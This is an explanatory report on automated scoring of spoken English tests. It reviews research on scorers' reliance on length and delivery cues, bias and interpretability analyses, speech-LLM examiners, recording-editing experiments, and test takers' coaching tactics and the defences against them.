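Training on human scores rewards a network for using simple measurements that predict those scores, such as silence and word count. In *An Effective Strategy for Modeling Score Ordinality and Non-uniform Intervals*, Lo, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked which simple measurements best predicted human marks for university students' spoken answers. The total amount of silence was among the most useful for predicting delivery marks, and word count for content marks. In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Shilin Gao, Mark Gales and Kate Knill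 of Cambridge University add that networks tend to rely on cues that are easy to extract, as well as cues that predict the score. Word count is one such cue, because counting words is much easier than following an argument.

### Early scorers that used only audio

Bannò and Matassoni (2022), in *Proficiency Assessment of L2 Spoken English Using wav2vec 2.0*, trained a network to sort recordings of Asian learners and native speakers into five levels. The network got 78% right from the audio, while BERT got 53% right from manual transcripts.

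The learners' levels came from a vocabulary test and other English tests, so raters' reactions to delivery in the recordings can't fully explain this result. But the paper describes splitting the data into training and test sets by answer rather than by speaker, so the network may have been trained on other answers from some of the test speakers. It may also have learned to associate certain accents with the levels where they were more common.

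In a second experiment, with Italian school students, the audio network was better than BERT even at predicting marks for relevance, which depends on what someone says. The test set had only 87 answers, and a single expert gave all the marks for each answer, so a halo effect could partly explain this result.

In a much larger study, *L2 Proficiency Assessment Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Bannò, Knill and colleagues (2022) trained scorers on Linguaskill tests from 31,475 people. On the general English test, the audio scorer's overall scores correlated with human scores at 0.908, compared with 0.929 for a BERT scorer and 0.932 for a feature-based one. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the audio scorer never gave anyone more than 4.6, which is between B2 and C1.

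The researchers suspect that high marks depend more on what people say, and that wav2vec 2.0 captures little information about words. This would fit the evidence that speaking speed stops increasing at around B2, since a scorer that relied on delivery would then have little basis for separating good speakers from excellent ones. Alternatively, averaging a minute of speech into a single set of numbers may have lost too much detail. Combining the audio scorer with the other two removed the ceiling, as expected if the audio scorer lacked information about words.

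### Do scorers rely on length more than examiners do?

Gao and colleagues tested for shortcuts in July 2026 using answers from the Speak & Improve website. Learners answered personal questions, gave opinions, described diagrams and discussed a topic. The training set had 39,490 answers, and the test set had 3,209 from 300 submissions.

The researchers trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, on automatic transcripts and wav2vec 2.0 on audio. For comparison, they used the language model Qwen2.5-72B to grade the transcripts "zero-shot", meaning without training on examiners' scores.

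Their test for a shortcut compares two rank correlations. If ŷ is the scorer's predictions, y the human scores and z a cue such as word count, a shortcut is present when

ρ(ŷ, z) is much greater than ρ(y, z).

In other words, the scorer's predictions follow the cue much more closely than human scores do. The table shows the results.

| Rank correlation with | Human scores | ModernBERT (transcript) | wav2vec 2.0 (audio) | Qwen, zero-shot (transcript) |
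|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 1 | 0.758 | 0.612 | 0.755 |
| Number of words | 0.659 | 0.872 | 0.780 | 0.733 |
| Number of different words | 0.680 | 0.911 | – | 0.792 |
| Speaking time | 0.450 | – | 0.705 | – |
| Speech recogniser's confidence | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.514 | 0.719 |

By this test, both trained scorers use length as a shortcut, but neither relies too much on recogniser confidence. Qwen's scores are closer to the human pattern. Gao and colleagues think this is because Qwen wasn't trained on the task and so couldn't learn its shortcuts.

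However, the audio scorer was weak. Ranking the answers by word count would have matched the human scores better (0.659) than the scorer did (0.612), so the audio results may not apply to better scorers.

### Would any good predictor fail this test?

An automated scorer's scores can correlate more strongly with word count than examiners' scores do, even if the scorer doesn't give word count too much weight. The following calculation, which was done for this report and not taken from Gao and colleagues' paper, shows why.

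Suppose that a scorer makes the smallest possible average squared error, given its input, and that it can work out the cue from that input. Its errors (y − ŷ) then cannot correlate with the cue. If people who gave long answers tended to get higher human scores than the scorer predicted, it could have reduced its errors by giving more credit for length. For the same reason, the errors cannot correlate with the predictions themselves. It follows that

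cov(ŷ, z) = cov(y, z) and cov(ŷ, y) = var(ŷ),

where cov is covariance and var is variance. Dividing the second equation by the standard deviations of ŷ and y shows that the scorer's accuracy, r(ŷ, y), equals the standard deviation of its predictions divided by that of the human scores. An accuracy of 0.758 thus means that the predictions are about 76% as spread out as the human scores. Dividing the first equation by the standard deviations of ŷ and z then gives

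r(ŷ, z) = r(y, z) ÷ r(ŷ, y).

So the scorer's correlation with the cue should equal the human scores' correlation with the cue divided by the scorer's accuracy. For ModernBERT and word count, the expected correlation is 0.659 ÷ 0.758 = 0.869, and the observed correlation is 0.872.

This is because human scores also vary with things the scorer cannot predict, such as an examiner's quirks or an accent that does not show in the transcript. This variation weakens the link between human scores and word count but is absent from the predictions. Even a scorer that made the best possible use of word count, but knew nothing else, would have an accuracy of 0.659 and a perfect correlation with word count (0.659 ÷ 0.659 = 1).

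| Scorer and cue | Expected from best prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, number of words | 0.869 | 0.872 |
| ModernBERT, number of different words | 0.897 | 0.911 |
| wav2vec 2.0, speaking time | 0.735 | 0.705 |
| Qwen, number of words | 0.873 | 0.733 |

If the observed figure is higher than the expected one, giving the cue less credit would improve agreement with human scores, and if it is lower, giving more credit would. ModernBERT gives almost exactly the amount of credit for length that best predicts human scores, and the audio scorer gives slightly too little for speaking time. Qwen gives far too little credit.

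The match is only approximate because the formula is exact for ordinary correlations, but the paper reports rank correlations, and because Gao and colleagues trained the audio scorer to rank answers correctly, not to minimise squared error. Still, the calculation shows that a gap between a scorer and human examiners does not by itself prove that the scorer relies on length more than the best prediction would.

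ModernBERT's reliance on length could still be a problem, because people might raise their scores by learning to say more without improving their English. Qwen's results also suggest that relying so heavily on length is unnecessary. Its scores agreed with human scores about as well as ModernBERT's did (0.755 versus 0.758) but followed word count much less closely.

### Training a scorer to depend less on length

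The designers of a feature-based scorer can simply reduce the weight on speaking time. A network that processes audio or a transcript has no such weight, so Gao and colleagues changed the goal of training. Their networks minimise

L = −ρ(ŷ, y) + λ × ρ(ŷ, z).

The first term rewards agreement with human scores, and the second penalises correlation with the cue. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger. (The researchers replace exact ranks with a smooth approximation, because training needs to know how a small change in a score would affect the result.)

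For example, suppose one version of a scorer correlates at 0.76 with human scores and 0.87 with word count, and another correlates at 0.74 and 0.66. With λ = 0, training would favour the first. With λ = 0.13, the first gets −0.76 + 0.13 × 0.87 = −0.647 and the second gets −0.654, so training would favour the second.

Gao and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 0.30 and describe two useful settings:

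- The "human-alignment" setting reduces the scorer's correlation with the cue to the level of the human scores. This took a λ of about 0.13 for ModernBERT and word count, and about 0.17 for wav2vec 2.0 and speaking time.
- The "malpractice-suppression" setting uses a larger λ to push the correlation below the human level, so that test takers have less to gain from talking for longer.

The researchers call the loss of accuracy in the first setting minimal overall but moderate for the audio scorer. Accuracy falls more sharply in the second setting. If a scorer already uses length in the way that best predicts human scores, any change to how it uses length will make its predictions less accurate.

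The penalty was fairly selective, since correlations with recogniser confidence hardly changed until λ was high. But ModernBERT's correlation with the number of different words fell along with its correlation with word count, because the two measures are themselves correlated at 0.953. Varied vocabulary is part of speaking ability, so the penalty may remove credit that people deserve. The stronger setting could also be unfair to people who say more because their English is better.

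Developers also have to know which cue to penalise. The correlations come from ordinary answers, so they do not show how the retrained scorers would treat someone who deliberately pads an answer.

### Looking for concepts inside a network

Two scorers can have the same correlations for different reasons, so some researchers look at the calculations inside the network. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, used a method with four steps:

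1. Run many people's answers through a trained scorer and record the numbers in one of its layers.
2. Choose a concept, such as having Dutch as a first language, and label each speaker as having it or not.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The direction that leads most directly from one group to the other, at right angles to the boundary between them, is the concept activation vector.
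4. Work out which direction in the layer would raise the score fastest, and compare it with the concept's direction.

The third step shows whether the network contains information about the concept, and the fourth shows whether that information affects the score. The comparison gives a number from 0 to 2 (one minus the cosine of the angle between the directions). A value of 1 means moving in the concept's direction does not change the score. Values below 1 mean it raises the score, and values above 1 mean it lowers the score.

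Labroo and colleagues studied two scorers, mainly using answers from BULATS, a Cambridge test of business English. One is a BERT model that uses transcripts, and the other is based on Whisper and uses both audio and transcripts. The study examined the concepts of proficiency level, gender, age and first language, but not speech rate or pauses.

The classifier could identify a speaker's gender from one layer of the Whisper scorer with 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and it could detect all eight first languages at least moderately well. Yet the sensitivity values in that layer were between 0.96 and 1.02 for gender, age and the two languages the researchers analysed further, Dutch and Gujarati, so the information about gender seemed to have little effect on the score.

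The BERT scorer contained much less information about gender, with accuracies of 57% and 52% in its two layers. But its scores were closely aligned with some other concepts. In the layer nearest the output, the alignment value was 0.46 for being at A2 level or above, 0.52 for Dutch and 1.10 for Gujarati.

Human raters scored the Dutch speakers 0.82 points higher on average than other speakers, so the Dutch result is not clear evidence of bias. The "Dutch" direction may largely represent good English. Speech rate would raise the same problem because fast speakers usually know more English, so researchers would need to compare fast and slow speakers with similar language ability.

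Small differences from 1 are more likely to be due to chance in layers with fewer numbers. This BERT layer has 20, and two random directions among 20 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.22 in size (1 ÷ √20). The Gujarati value of 1.10 could therefore easily be due to chance, while 0.46 and 0.52 are harder to explain that way. The Whisper layer has 2,048 numbers, which lowers the typical cosine to about 0.02, so it is difficult to compare the two scorers' sensitivity directly.

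Labroo and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which translate a layer into a larger set of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. This made the concepts easier to detect but weakened their apparent effect on the score. In the small BERT layer, the value for Dutch rose from 0.52 to 0.92. Using sparse autoencoders can therefore make a scorer look much less sensitive to a concept even though the scorer has not changed.

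### Which parts of a recording matter?

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a speaking test, they would ideally highlight the parts of the recording that affected the score, such as a long pause or a mispronounced word. Some methods calculate how the score would respond to a tiny change in each part, while others silence parts of the recording and measure how the score changes.

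Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether four such methods give consistent results. For each of three tasks (identifying a speaker's gender, recognising individual speakers and working out what a spoken command meant), they trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times, changing only the random starting point. Each task's nine versions had almost perfect accuracy and agreed on nearly every recording, so their attribution maps should have been similar too.

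Methods that rate how important each part of a recording is to a network's score often gave different results for different networks. The researchers took the 20% of each recording that a method rated most important and measured how much this selection overlapped between pairs of networks. The overlap was below 60% for most methods and barely better than chance for some. Adding up the ratings over whole words did not increase the agreement.

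The exception was silencing one whole word at a time in the command task, where a few words determine the answer. No method worked consistently for gender or speaker identity, probably because the clues are spread across the whole recording.

Shen and colleagues did not test proficiency scoring, but speed and rhythm are also spread across a recording. A map that highlights one pause is therefore weak evidence that the pause lowered the score, unless the map stays the same when the developers retrain the network. Even then, the map could be wrong each time. A more direct test is to change the accent or timing of a recording and see whether the score changes.

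### Speech language models as examiners

Speech language models accept audio, so they could in principle judge both the words and the delivery, but the models tested so far have done this poorly without being trained for it.

In *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio, a relatively small model, to rate 5,000 English sentences read aloud by Mandarin speakers. Its fluency ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.053). On average, it gave 7.59 out of 10 to recordings that humans rated at least 7 for fluency, and 7.55 to the rest. Humans rated 863 recordings 6 or lower for pronunciation accuracy, but the model rated none of them that low. The researchers suggest that training to be helpful and polite may have made it less likely to give low scores.

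More powerful models usually did better, but not always. *OpenEnded* (2026) found that on tests with open-ended answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 was not clearly better than Gemini 2.0, while Qwen2-Audio and another open model were much worse than either. All of these models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may be considerably better.

Describing the sound in writing has not solved the problem either. In *Read to Hear* (2025), a language model judged prosody poorly from a standard notation for intonation, even with explicit instructions. Uehara found no benefit from marking where pauses occur.

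Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2-Audio on human-scored Linguaskill answers. This raised its correlation with human scores from 0.371 to 0.892 for short answers on a topic.

They also trained scorers on only the read-aloud sentences, then used them to score the whole test. The table shows how well each scorer's overall scores correlated with human scores on the general English test.

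| Scorer | Trained on every part | Trained only on reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.954 | 0.911 |
| BERT (transcripts) | 0.942 | 0.888 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 0.934 | 0.847 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the 0.911 as a sign that Qwen2-Audio can assess grammar and word use. But people who read aloud do not choose their own words or build their own sentences, so their marks can teach a scorer very little about either. The result may instead show how well delivery predicts marks for free speech. Even BERT did well, although transcripts of people reading set sentences differ mainly because of misreadings and speech-recognition errors. (Reading aloud also makes up a fifth of the overall score, which helps all three scorers a little.)

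Another study suggests that trained models score delivery more accurately than individual sounds. In *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs for Multi-Aspect, Multi-Rater L2 Reading-Speech Assessment*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-Audio on half of the same 5,000 sentences and tested it on the other half. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85 for fluency, 0.84 for prosody and 0.76 for pronunciation accuracy. The human raters, by contrast, agreed with each other most about accuracy. The researchers note that computers have long been better at measuring timing than the quality of speech sounds.

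A language model can also score speaking tests fairly well from transcripts alone. In *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs*, Bannò, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B transcripts of Speak & Improve answers and official descriptions of ten aspects of proficiency, including vocabulary, grammar, coherence and fluency. Gao and colleagues used the same method for their Qwen results. The average of Qwen2.5-72B's ratings correlated at 0.761 with human scores, compared with 0.727 for a trained BERT scorer and 0.821 for Qwen2-Audio trained on the same kinds of answers. Qwen2-Audio may have done better because it used the recordings or because it was trained on examiners' scores, which Qwen2.5-72B was not.

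The researchers then calculated the weights on the ten ratings that best predicted human scores. Fluency had the largest weight in two of the four parts of the test, while vocabulary generally had a small one. This doesn't show that timing mattered most, because the model had to judge fluency from Whisper's transcripts, which often lack hesitations. The ten ratings also overlapped a lot, and expressing ideas precisely had a negative weight in every part. Feature-based scorers have the same problem.

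### Can a model explain its own score?

A speech language model can write reasons for its grades, which might seem to make these indirect methods unnecessary. In *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-Audio to rate a recording's accuracy, fluency and prosody, rate each word and sound, and then explain its ratings. They used another language model to check whether the explanations matched the ratings.

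The general tone of the model's explanations usually matched its ratings. Its explanations were negative for 88% of the recordings it rated low for accuracy, but for only 45% of those that human raters rated low.

The explanations were less reliable on details. They rarely mentioned particular words or sounds, and when they did, the comments often conflicted with both the human ratings and the model's own ratings. One explanation referred to "a slight error in the second letter" of "troops", which describes the spelling and not the sound. So an explanation that mentions grammar or pauses is not good evidence that either affected the score.

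## What happens to the score when only the voice or timing is changed?

Researchers can test more directly what a scorer relies on by changing one property of a recording, leaving the words alone and scoring it again. For example, they can cut the pause from "I like cities because there is always [pause] something to do" and compare the two scores. The vocabulary, grammar and ideas are the same in both versions, so any difference in score must come from the edit.

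The correlations in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* compare different people, and those who say more may also know more English. An editing experiment compares each recording with an altered copy, so the speaker is the same in both.

### How researchers edit recordings

Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, worked out a general procedure. They make several edited copies of a recording, each faster, slower, higher, lower, noisier or more echoing than the original. The model's sensitivity to a property is the average of

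(output for the original − output for an edited copy).

Researchers have tested how altering a recording affects networks that recognise spoken commands and emotions. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", most changes of speed made little difference, but at about double speed the network became much less confident that the speaker wanted to increase something. Across a set of English commands, speeding up the recording lowered the probability of the chosen action by 0.13 on average, and adding noise lowered it by 0.37. The same test on a speaking-test scorer would measure the change in the score.

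The choice of edit matters because one edit can change several measurements. The table shows how edits would change the measurements for speaker A from the earlier example, who produced 45 syllables in 20 seconds, including 5 seconds of silence.

| Measure | Original | Whole recording stretched by 15% | Every pause cut in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 20 s | 23 s | 17.5 s |
| Speech rate | 2.25 per second | 1.96 | 2.57 |
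| Articulation rate | 3.0 per second | 2.61 | 3.0 |
| Pause ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

If the score falls after the first edit but does not rise after the second, the scorer probably relies on articulation rate, not speech rate or pause ratio.

Stretching can also increase the number of pauses a program counts. If the minimum is 250 milliseconds, a 230-millisecond gap is ignored in the original recording but counted when stretched to about 265. *Revisiting Rule-Based Stuttering Detection* (2025) illustrates the general problem with fixed thresholds. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a stuttering detector with fixed thresholds scored 0.81 at normal speed, 0.42 at half speed and 0.39 at double speed. One that adjusted to the speaker's rate scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.77 at the same speeds.

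Pastor and colleagues also silenced one word at a time to see which words mattered. In a speaking test, the results would be hard to interpret because silencing a word also adds a pause, and either the missing word or the pause could lower the score.

### Experiments on timing and stress

No published study appears to have changed the timing or stress of recordings and then run them through the scorer of a major test, such as TOEFL, PTE Academic or the Duolingo English Test. The closest evidence comes from research systems.

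Liu (2026), in *Scoring L2 Pronunciation Without Synthesis*, built a pronunciation scorer from a text-to-speech model trained on native speech. The scorer adds noise to a learner's recording and measures how much better the model predicts the original speech when given the right text than when given a different text or none. A larger improvement gives a higher score.

Liu tested the scorer on English sentences read aloud by Mandarin speakers. The best single-model version correlated at 0.626 with the overall human ratings. A simple formula using recording length, text length, speaking rate and age did just as well (0.627), so the correlation alone could not show whether the scorer measured anything beyond length and speed.

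Liu then edited 100 recordings, or the texts that the scorer compared them with.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One word of the text replaced | −40.1% |
| One character of the text changed | −10.6% |
| Recording time-stretched by 15% | −20% to −29% |
| One second of silence added at each end, scorer averages the whole recording | −32.5% |
| Same silence, scorer averages only the speech | +2.8% (not statistically significant) |
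| Volume raised by 6 decibels | +0.1% |
| Loud background noise added | −88% |

The scorer clearly responds to whether the speech matches the text, unlike a formula based only on length and speed. But a modest change of tempo lowered the score at least half as much as a wrong word did. Liu reports no human ratings of the edited recordings, so it is unclear whether people would have lowered their scores too. The percentages also refer to the program's raw output, so a 20% drop does not necessarily mean losing 20% of the marks on a test.

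Averaging over the whole recording explains the effect of silence. Recordings in this collection last about four seconds, so two extra seconds of silence make them about 50% longer. If the silence adds nothing to the score, averaging multiplies the score by 4 ÷ 6, a drop of 33%, which is almost exactly what Liu observed. Some of the wav2vec 2.0 scorers described earlier also average over the whole recording, so silence before or after the answer could affect their scores unless developers trim it or the network learns to ignore it during training.

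The closest experiment on stress used Japanese, in which words have patterns of high and low pitch and getting a pattern wrong can change a word's meaning. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) studied programs that predict how natural a voice will sound to listeners. They used a speech synthesiser to swap high and low pitch in some phrases, then asked 15 native speakers to rate the results from 1 to 5.

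The average human rating was 4.00 with no swaps, 3.19 with swaps in 10–20% of phrases and 2.16 with swaps in 80–90%. The average rating from each of the six programs changed by no more than 0.1. The programs had not been trained on Japanese speech, which may partly explain the result. They also rate naturalness, not language ability. Still, the result shows that a network can process the full recording and fail to detect errors that are obvious to listeners. A speaking-test scorer could give plausible scores overall and still fail to detect the misplaced stress in "ciTY".

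Five of the six programs also tended to give deeper voices higher ratings. Among 20 natural voices, the correlation between average pitch and these programs' ratings ranged from −0.53 to −0.79, while pitch had almost no relationship with human ratings (−0.06). When the researchers shifted the pitch of recordings, the same five programs still gave higher ratings to lower-pitched versions. A speaking-test scorer that did this would put people with higher voices at a disadvantage.

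Takagi and colleagues also changed the speed of recordings, from half to double the original speed. Human ratings were highest near the middle of that range and fell when the speech was much faster or slower, while the programs showed no comparably strong pattern. An experiment on a speaking test should therefore report the effects of speeding up and slowing down separately. If both lowered the score, the overall correlation between speed and score could be close to zero even though the scorer was sensitive to speed.

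### The same script in different accents

To test for accent bias, researchers can have synthetic or real voices with different accents read the same script, then compare how a model rates them. Suppose the model rates both delivery and content, and one accent gets lower ratings for both. The lower delivery rating could be defensible if the accent made the speech harder to understand. The lower content rating would be much harder to defend, at least if the model could transcribe every word, because every voice read the same script.

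Accent effects can vary a lot with the task. *VIBE* (2026) tested 12 audio models with recordings of real people reading the same text. In a follow-up with 24 speakers from another collection, the average measure of accent bias was 8.25 when the models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed a candidate, the lowest of the five tasks. The models ranked in a fairly similar order from most to least biased in both collections (a correlation of 0.76), so the differences between models were not due only to one set of speakers. Reviewing a candidate seems closer to grading a test than giving advice does, so not every model will necessarily have a large accent bias as an examiner.

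How researchers ask for a judgement may also affect whether they detect a bias. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared models' replies to the same words spoken in six accents. For LFM2-Audio, average helpfulness differed by 0.59 points between the accents that got the most and least helpful replies, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. Direct comparisons between replies to two accents showed a clearer pattern than separate ratings. A small bias could likewise go unnoticed in a scorer that gives only whole-number grades, because most recordings would get the same grade in every accent.

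In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues instead kept the voice the same, pairing identical recordings of native speech with different faces. If a model's rating of language proficiency changes between faces, neither the words nor the voice can be the reason. This check would be useful for any test that gives a model video of the speaker.

### Changing the words instead

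A complete test also needs the opposite experiment, which keeps the delivery the same and makes the language better or worse. If neither kind of change affected the score, the scorer would be useless, however robust it looked in experiments on timing.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) ran a version of this experiment on written answers. In a test of skills such as collaboration and critical thinking, students read or watched a workplace or study dilemma and wrote what they would do. The scorer uses language models to find relevant features in each answer and a regression formula to convert those features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test.

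The researchers altered 545 answers in several ways and scored them again. The effect size is the change in the average score relative to the spread of scores.

| Version of the answer | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
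| Random typing errors, at a rate of 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Rewritten in much simpler language | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| Matched with another question about the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

This scorer did not reward length alone. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average score. However, Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier experiment in which repeating an essay raised a different neural scorer's marks by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6, so a good result for one scorer is weak evidence about another.

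The stock phrase raised the average score only slightly, but it also reduced the spread of scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which means weaker answers tended to gain more than stronger ones. Some of this narrowing could be random variation from scoring the answers a second time, but the spread barely changed (to 1.15) when the researchers added a sentence that only named the skill.

Walsh and Ivan wanted their scorer to ignore spelling and sentence structure, but grammar and vocabulary are central to a language test, so adding grammatical errors should lower a speaking-test score. The off-topic experiment would be easier to adapt to speaking tests. A provider could pair real recordings with the wrong questions and check whether the scores fall, without editing any audio. This would be especially informative for the TOEFL interview, for which ETS has not published a feature that measures relevance.

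### Side effects of editing and synthetic speech

Software that changes the speed or pitch of a recording can leave it sounding slightly metallic or blurred, and a scorer may respond to that damage instead of the intended change. Takagi and colleagues therefore also ran recordings through the same software with the speed or pitch set to its original value. Suppose an untouched recording scores 4.0, a processed copy at the original speed scores 3.7, and a slower copy scores 3.4. The processing accounts for 0.3 of the drop and the slower speed for the other 0.3. This correction is imperfect because larger changes usually do more damage.

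Edited speech can also be unlike anything a person would produce. People who slow down tend to lengthen vowels more than consonants and to pause more, while basic time-stretching lengthens everything equally. Cutting out a pause may leave an abrupt join or half a breath. A neural scorer could give such recordings odd scores because its training data contained nothing similar. This may partly explain why time-stretching had such a large effect on Liu's scorer.

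Editing the voice or timing of a recording can also change its transcript. If faster speech causes more recognition errors, a scorer that uses the transcript will receive a worse answer even though the speaker's words are the same. Researchers can separate these errors from the direct effect of the edit by comparing the transcripts before and after it, or by giving the scorer the original transcript in both cases.

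Synthetic accents avoid the joins, but two synthetic voices seldom differ only in accent. One may also be slower, higher or less natural. Pitch strongly affected the programs that Takagi and colleagues tested, so a deeper voice for one accent could produce a score difference that looks like accent bias. Using several voices per accent and matching them for speed and pitch would help.

Researchers can also ask people what the voices sound like. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) had listeners rate synthetic voices from ElevenLabs and Speechify for smoothness, naturalness, speed and ease of listening, and guess each speaker's accent. If listeners cannot recognise a supposedly Nigerian voice as Nigerian, a low score for it is weak evidence of how a scorer treats Nigerians. Recordings of real people avoid this problem, but real people differ in more than accent, so a study needs many speakers.

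The hardest problem is that changing the timing may change how well the speech communicates. Pastor and colleagues suspected that doubling the speed of the heating command had made its opening words hard to understand. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) is about using timing changes to make speech easier to understand. In Bosker's experiment, human listeners also changed their fluency ratings when researchers altered speed and pauses. A scorer that lowers a fluency mark after such an edit may therefore be following its rubric, and only human ratings of the same edited recordings can show whether it lowers the mark too much.

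Separate marks for vocabulary, grammar or relevance are easier to interpret, because a longer pause does not reduce a speaker's vocabulary or make the answer less relevant, as long as listeners can still make out every word. If those marks fall when only the timing changes, the scorer is using delivery as a proxy for something it is supposed to measure separately.

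## Can test takers raise their scores without improving their language?

Test takers can change the rate, pauses and stress in their own speech, as researchers do in recordings. Someone might learn to talk faster and pause less in a few days, without learning any more English. If that person's score then rises, the gain probably comes from delivery alone. Many people have a strong reason to try this, but few studies have measured the results well.

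### What coaches advise

Some people change how they speak when they know a computer will score them. Xi, Schmidgall and Wang (2016), in *Chinese Users' Perceptions of the Use of Automated Scoring*, surveyed 227 people in China who had taken a TOEFL practice test that used SpeechRater. About three-quarters knew a computer would score them, and 34 said they changed how they answered because of it. Of these, 23 tried to pronounce words very carefully, 19 kept talking even if they made little sense, 16 spoke as fast as they could, and 14 tried to organise their answers carefully.

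Only 7% of the whole sample said they had rushed, and 8% said they had kept talking whether or not they made sense. But this was a practice test, and some interviewees said they had not changed their approach because they wanted practice, not a high score. Three said they didn't know what the computer was scoring. Someone who needs a visa has more to gain from a high score, and can easily find a coach who claims to know how the scoring works. The survey does not show whether either tactic raised anyone's score.

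Much of the online advice about PTE Academic is to keep talking. Daga (2026), a PTE and IELTS coach, tells test takers to avoid mid-sentence pauses of more than half a second and to stress the content words. E2Language's *How to Increase Your PTE Oral Fluency* defines fluency as speaking continuously without unnecessary pauses or fillers, however many mistakes a person makes. Alfa PTE's *PTE Speaking Format* recommends a template for describing images and tells people to speak confidently even if they miss some details.

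Some of this is good advice for speaking to people as well. Listeners give lower ratings to speakers who often pause within clauses, and English speakers normally stress content words. Other advice is harder to defend. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), a paper from Pearson, reports that coaches have told people to fill all the available time, even with repeated phrases or irrelevant material. Some test takers also imitate a British accent, talk like a robot or speak unnaturally fast because they have heard that the program gives higher scores for it.

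Hughes and Clesham believe this advice rests on wrong assumptions about the scorer. Pearson's *PTE Academic speaking test tips* also warn that speaking too quickly will reduce the score. Even if that is true, a slow speaker could still gain by speeding up to a normal pace.

Templates are another way to sound fluent, because someone reciting a memorised answer has little to plan and so little reason to hesitate. In one PTE task, test takers have 40 seconds to describe an image. Hughes and Clesham quote a template in which the speaker calls the picture beautiful, lists colours and numbers, and concludes that the picture is very informative. Some people choose the colours and numbers before seeing the image. According to Hughes and Clesham, the resulting answers do not score especially well.

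### Do scores actually rise?

The best-known study of PTE preparation, *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices* (Knoch, Huisman and colleagues, 2020), reports interviews with 60 people who had taken the test more than once. Significant improvements were most common in speaking, and some of the strategies people used for it had nothing to do with the ability being tested. Many had worked on fluency and pronunciation, often because a coach or a high-scoring friend had suggested that speaking faster could help, according to *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation of the New Version* (Zou, Zheng and Wang, 2025).

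Zou and colleagues interviewed ten Chinese people who had taken PTE Academic. Test takers said they had raised their speaking scores by talking without pausing and by changing their voice quality. One said a person could score very high in speaking without being an especially strong speaker.

These accounts are suggestive, but neither study compared coached people with similar people who had no coaching. People may improve their English between attempts, and some would score higher the second time even without improving. Suppose someone needs 79 on PTE's 10–90 scale and would average 75 over many attempts. If they get 71 on a bad day and retake the test, their expected score is still 75, a gain of four points with no change in ability or technique. People who score 79 on a good day have no reason to retake the test, so those who do are disproportionately people who scored below their own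 average.

Other studies give less reason to think that coaching works. Zou and colleagues describe Ma's 2014 study of 25 students at a Beijing test-preparation centre who took PTE Academic twice, about six months apart. The small gains Ma identified were in listening and writing.

Gong (2023), in *Challenges and opportunities for spoken English learning and instruction*, surveyed 153 students at a Chinese university who had recently taken TOEFL. They rated 15 statements about how SpeechRater had affected their everyday learning and 15 about how it had affected their test preparation. Speaking scores correlated positively with the ratings for everyday learning but did not correlate with those for test preparation. This is weak evidence against the idea that preparing for the machine raises scores, because weaker students may do more of this preparation, which would hide any benefit, and human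 raters also contributed to the TOEFL scores.

The clearest demonstration that people can fool an automated scorer comes from writing rather than speaking. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how ETS challenged people to trick its essay-scoring program. Xi, Schmidgall and Wang report that those with more expertise were more likely to get higher scores from the program than from human raters. ETS later added flags for such essays, according to a 2014 summary by Powers and colleagues. Coaching in delivery plausibly raises speaking scores, but most of the published evidence is test takers' self-reports.

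### Catching off-topic and memorised answers

The simplest defence is a relevance checker, which compares the transcript of an answer with the question and flags a poor match. It also has to work for questions that were not in its training data, since tests keep adding new ones. *Gated Convolutional Bidirectional Attention-based Model for Off-topic Spoken Response Detection* (Zha, Li and Lin, 2020) presents a checker designed for this. *Complementary Systems for Off-Topic Spoken Response Detection* (Raina, Gales and Knill, 2020) describes another checker, built by Cambridge researchers.

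Since 2009, PTE Academic has checked whether answers are on topic. Hughes and Clesham explain that an answer gets zero if it is completely off topic, too short, unintelligible or not in English. This stops test takers from earning points by reciting the same speech about football in reply to every question. It is much less effective against a template with gaps for the topic, because the speaker can fill them with words from the question.

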